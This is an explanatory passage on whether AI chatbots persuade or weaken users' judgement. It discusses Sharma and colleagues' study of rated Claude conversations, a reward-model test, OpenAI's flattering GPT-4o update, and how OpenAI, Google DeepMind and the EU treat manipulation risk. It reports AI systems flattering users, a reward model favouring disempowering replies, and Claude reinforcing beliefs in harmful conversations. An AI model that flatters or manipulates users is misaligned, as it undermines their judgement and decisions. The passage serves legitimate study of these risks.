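0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 70% = 74%

Conversations with potential for harm could be 12 points more popular because the people having them rate more generously. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern within each subject area, so differences in topic are unlikely to explain it, but people who discuss the same topic can still differ in how generously they rate. The data also don't show how the same person would have rated a different reply, and most users never give a rating.

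Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. Potential for harm became more common in the rated conversations over the year, rising sharply around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The new models may have contributed, but the increase continued gradually for months, and users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. People may also have had less reason to rate technical conversations as models made fewer ordinary mistakes, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of the sample.

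A separate test came closer to showing what training would reward. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 artificial conversations and kept the 360 most likely to draw harmful replies. They then generated 32 replies to each and had a reward model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, choose among them. It sometimes chose more disempowering replies over less disempowering ones. All 32 replies answered the same prompt, so differences between users can't explain this result. Because the prompts were not typical of real use, the test can't show how often this happens in practice.

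To find out whether a chatbot's manner weakens people's judgement, a developer would have to give similar users different versions and then measure their judgement. OpenAI's A/B test compared versions but measured only what people liked and how they used the product. Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of harm but did not compare versions.

### How developers treat persuasion

Developers also publish frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they test for before releasing a model. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy, and rated each risk from low to critical. It stopped tracking persuasion on 15 April 2025, nine days before it began releasing the GPT-4o update.

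Under the new version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks an ability only if the risk meets five criteria:

- There is a plausible path from the ability to severe harm.
- Tests can measure the ability.
- The harm could be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- The harm was not already possible with older tools, at the same scale or cost.
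- The harm is immediate, or nobody can feasibly undo it.

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI says that persuasion does not fit the framework's criteria, but does not specify which ones it fails. The company says it will instead rely on its Model Spec, limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It also argues that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as laws on labelling the origin of AI-generated content.

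Persuasion probably fails the last criterion, which requires harm to be immediate or irreversible. In the experiments with expert persuaders, most of the AI's effect on opinions had faded months later, and people can usually change their minds again. But this rule will tend to exclude any influence that builds up slowly, however many people it affects.

Critics objected to the change. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* pointed out that OpenAI had not even made persuasion a "research category", its label for risks that do not yet meet the criteria but deserve more study. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI seemed to be removing persuasion from its core risks and leaving it to society and regulators, or to its ordinary usage rules.

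Google moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when Google DeepMind (2025) announced a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this threshold if, without added protections, someone could misuse it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a likely result. A Google DeepMind representative told Axios that the company had developed new tests for this ability, including some with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

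Google kept the wording of the manipulation threshold in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, and still calls the threshold exploratory. It raised the recommended protection against model theft from security level 2 to 2+, but it made the same change for its weapons and cyberattack thresholds, so this is no sign of greater concern about manipulation. If a model reaches the manipulation threshold, Google has to document why its safeguards are adequate before releasing the model to the public.

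Google and OpenAI partly agree about the facts. Google explains its fairly modest security level by noting that manipulation causes harm more slowly than other misuse and that society can defend itself. OpenAI also looks to society for solutions. They disagree about whether a slow harm belongs in a framework for severe risks. Google's threshold also leaves a lot to judgement, because Google doesn't specify how many people a model would have to influence, or by how much.

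Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) agree to assess their most capable models for four kinds of serious risk, including harmful manipulation. This covers using a model to distort what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do. Companies can use the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI took on the duty to assess manipulation when it signed the Code, a few months after removing persuasion from its own framework.

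These thresholds might not have stopped the GPT-4o update. They concern models that could cause harm on a very large scale, usually through misuse, whereas the updated model flattered ordinary users, which nobody had intended. OpenAI's promise to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour is more relevant to that kind of failure.

### From experiments to influence at scale

Simon doubts that AI's success in persuasion experiments will give it much influence over society. He argues that getting people's attention is difficult, and that changing an opinion they already hold is even harder. He expects these obstacles to limit beneficial uses, such as helping people quit smoking, as well as harmful ones.

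The evidence on settled opinions is mixed. In the largest study by Hackenburg and colleagues, people who initially disagreed with the chatbot moved further than average. But they also had more room to move, and participants may hold many policy opinions only loosely. Most effects faded within a year, which supports Simon more clearly.

Simon's argument about attention is convincing for political campaigns, which have to find an audience, but less so for the companies that run chatbots, whose users already come to them for advice. The best reply to him is a study that Sharma and colleagues published months before his article. They found people returning dozens or even hundreds of times within one conversation to ask what to do, whether they were in the wrong or what to write to a partner. Some of these people then sent the messages or ended the relationships.

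A small influence could matter at this scale. If a chatbot's default answers moved opinions on some issue by half a point, and 40% of adults asked it about that issue, the average shift would be 0.2 points, compared with 0.13 in the earlier example of a campaign chatbot that few voters talk to. These figures are invented, but a company's chatbot could have more influence than a campaign's in this way, despite being far less persuasive, because more people use it. A company can also quickly change how its chatbot treats a very large number of people. OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update in two days.

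This reply also has limits, because the conversations that Sharma and colleagues flagged as severe are rare, and in many of them Claude strengthened beliefs users already held. That is different from moving a population towards a view that someone else has chosen. Even without Claude, some of those users might have sent an angry message or ended a relationship. Simon's doubts about campaigns therefore remain reasonable, but the influence of chatbots on people who already rely on them is still largely unmeasured. Developers could measure it in the A/B tests they already run by asking consenting users, a few weeks later, what they decided and whether they still agree with the decision.
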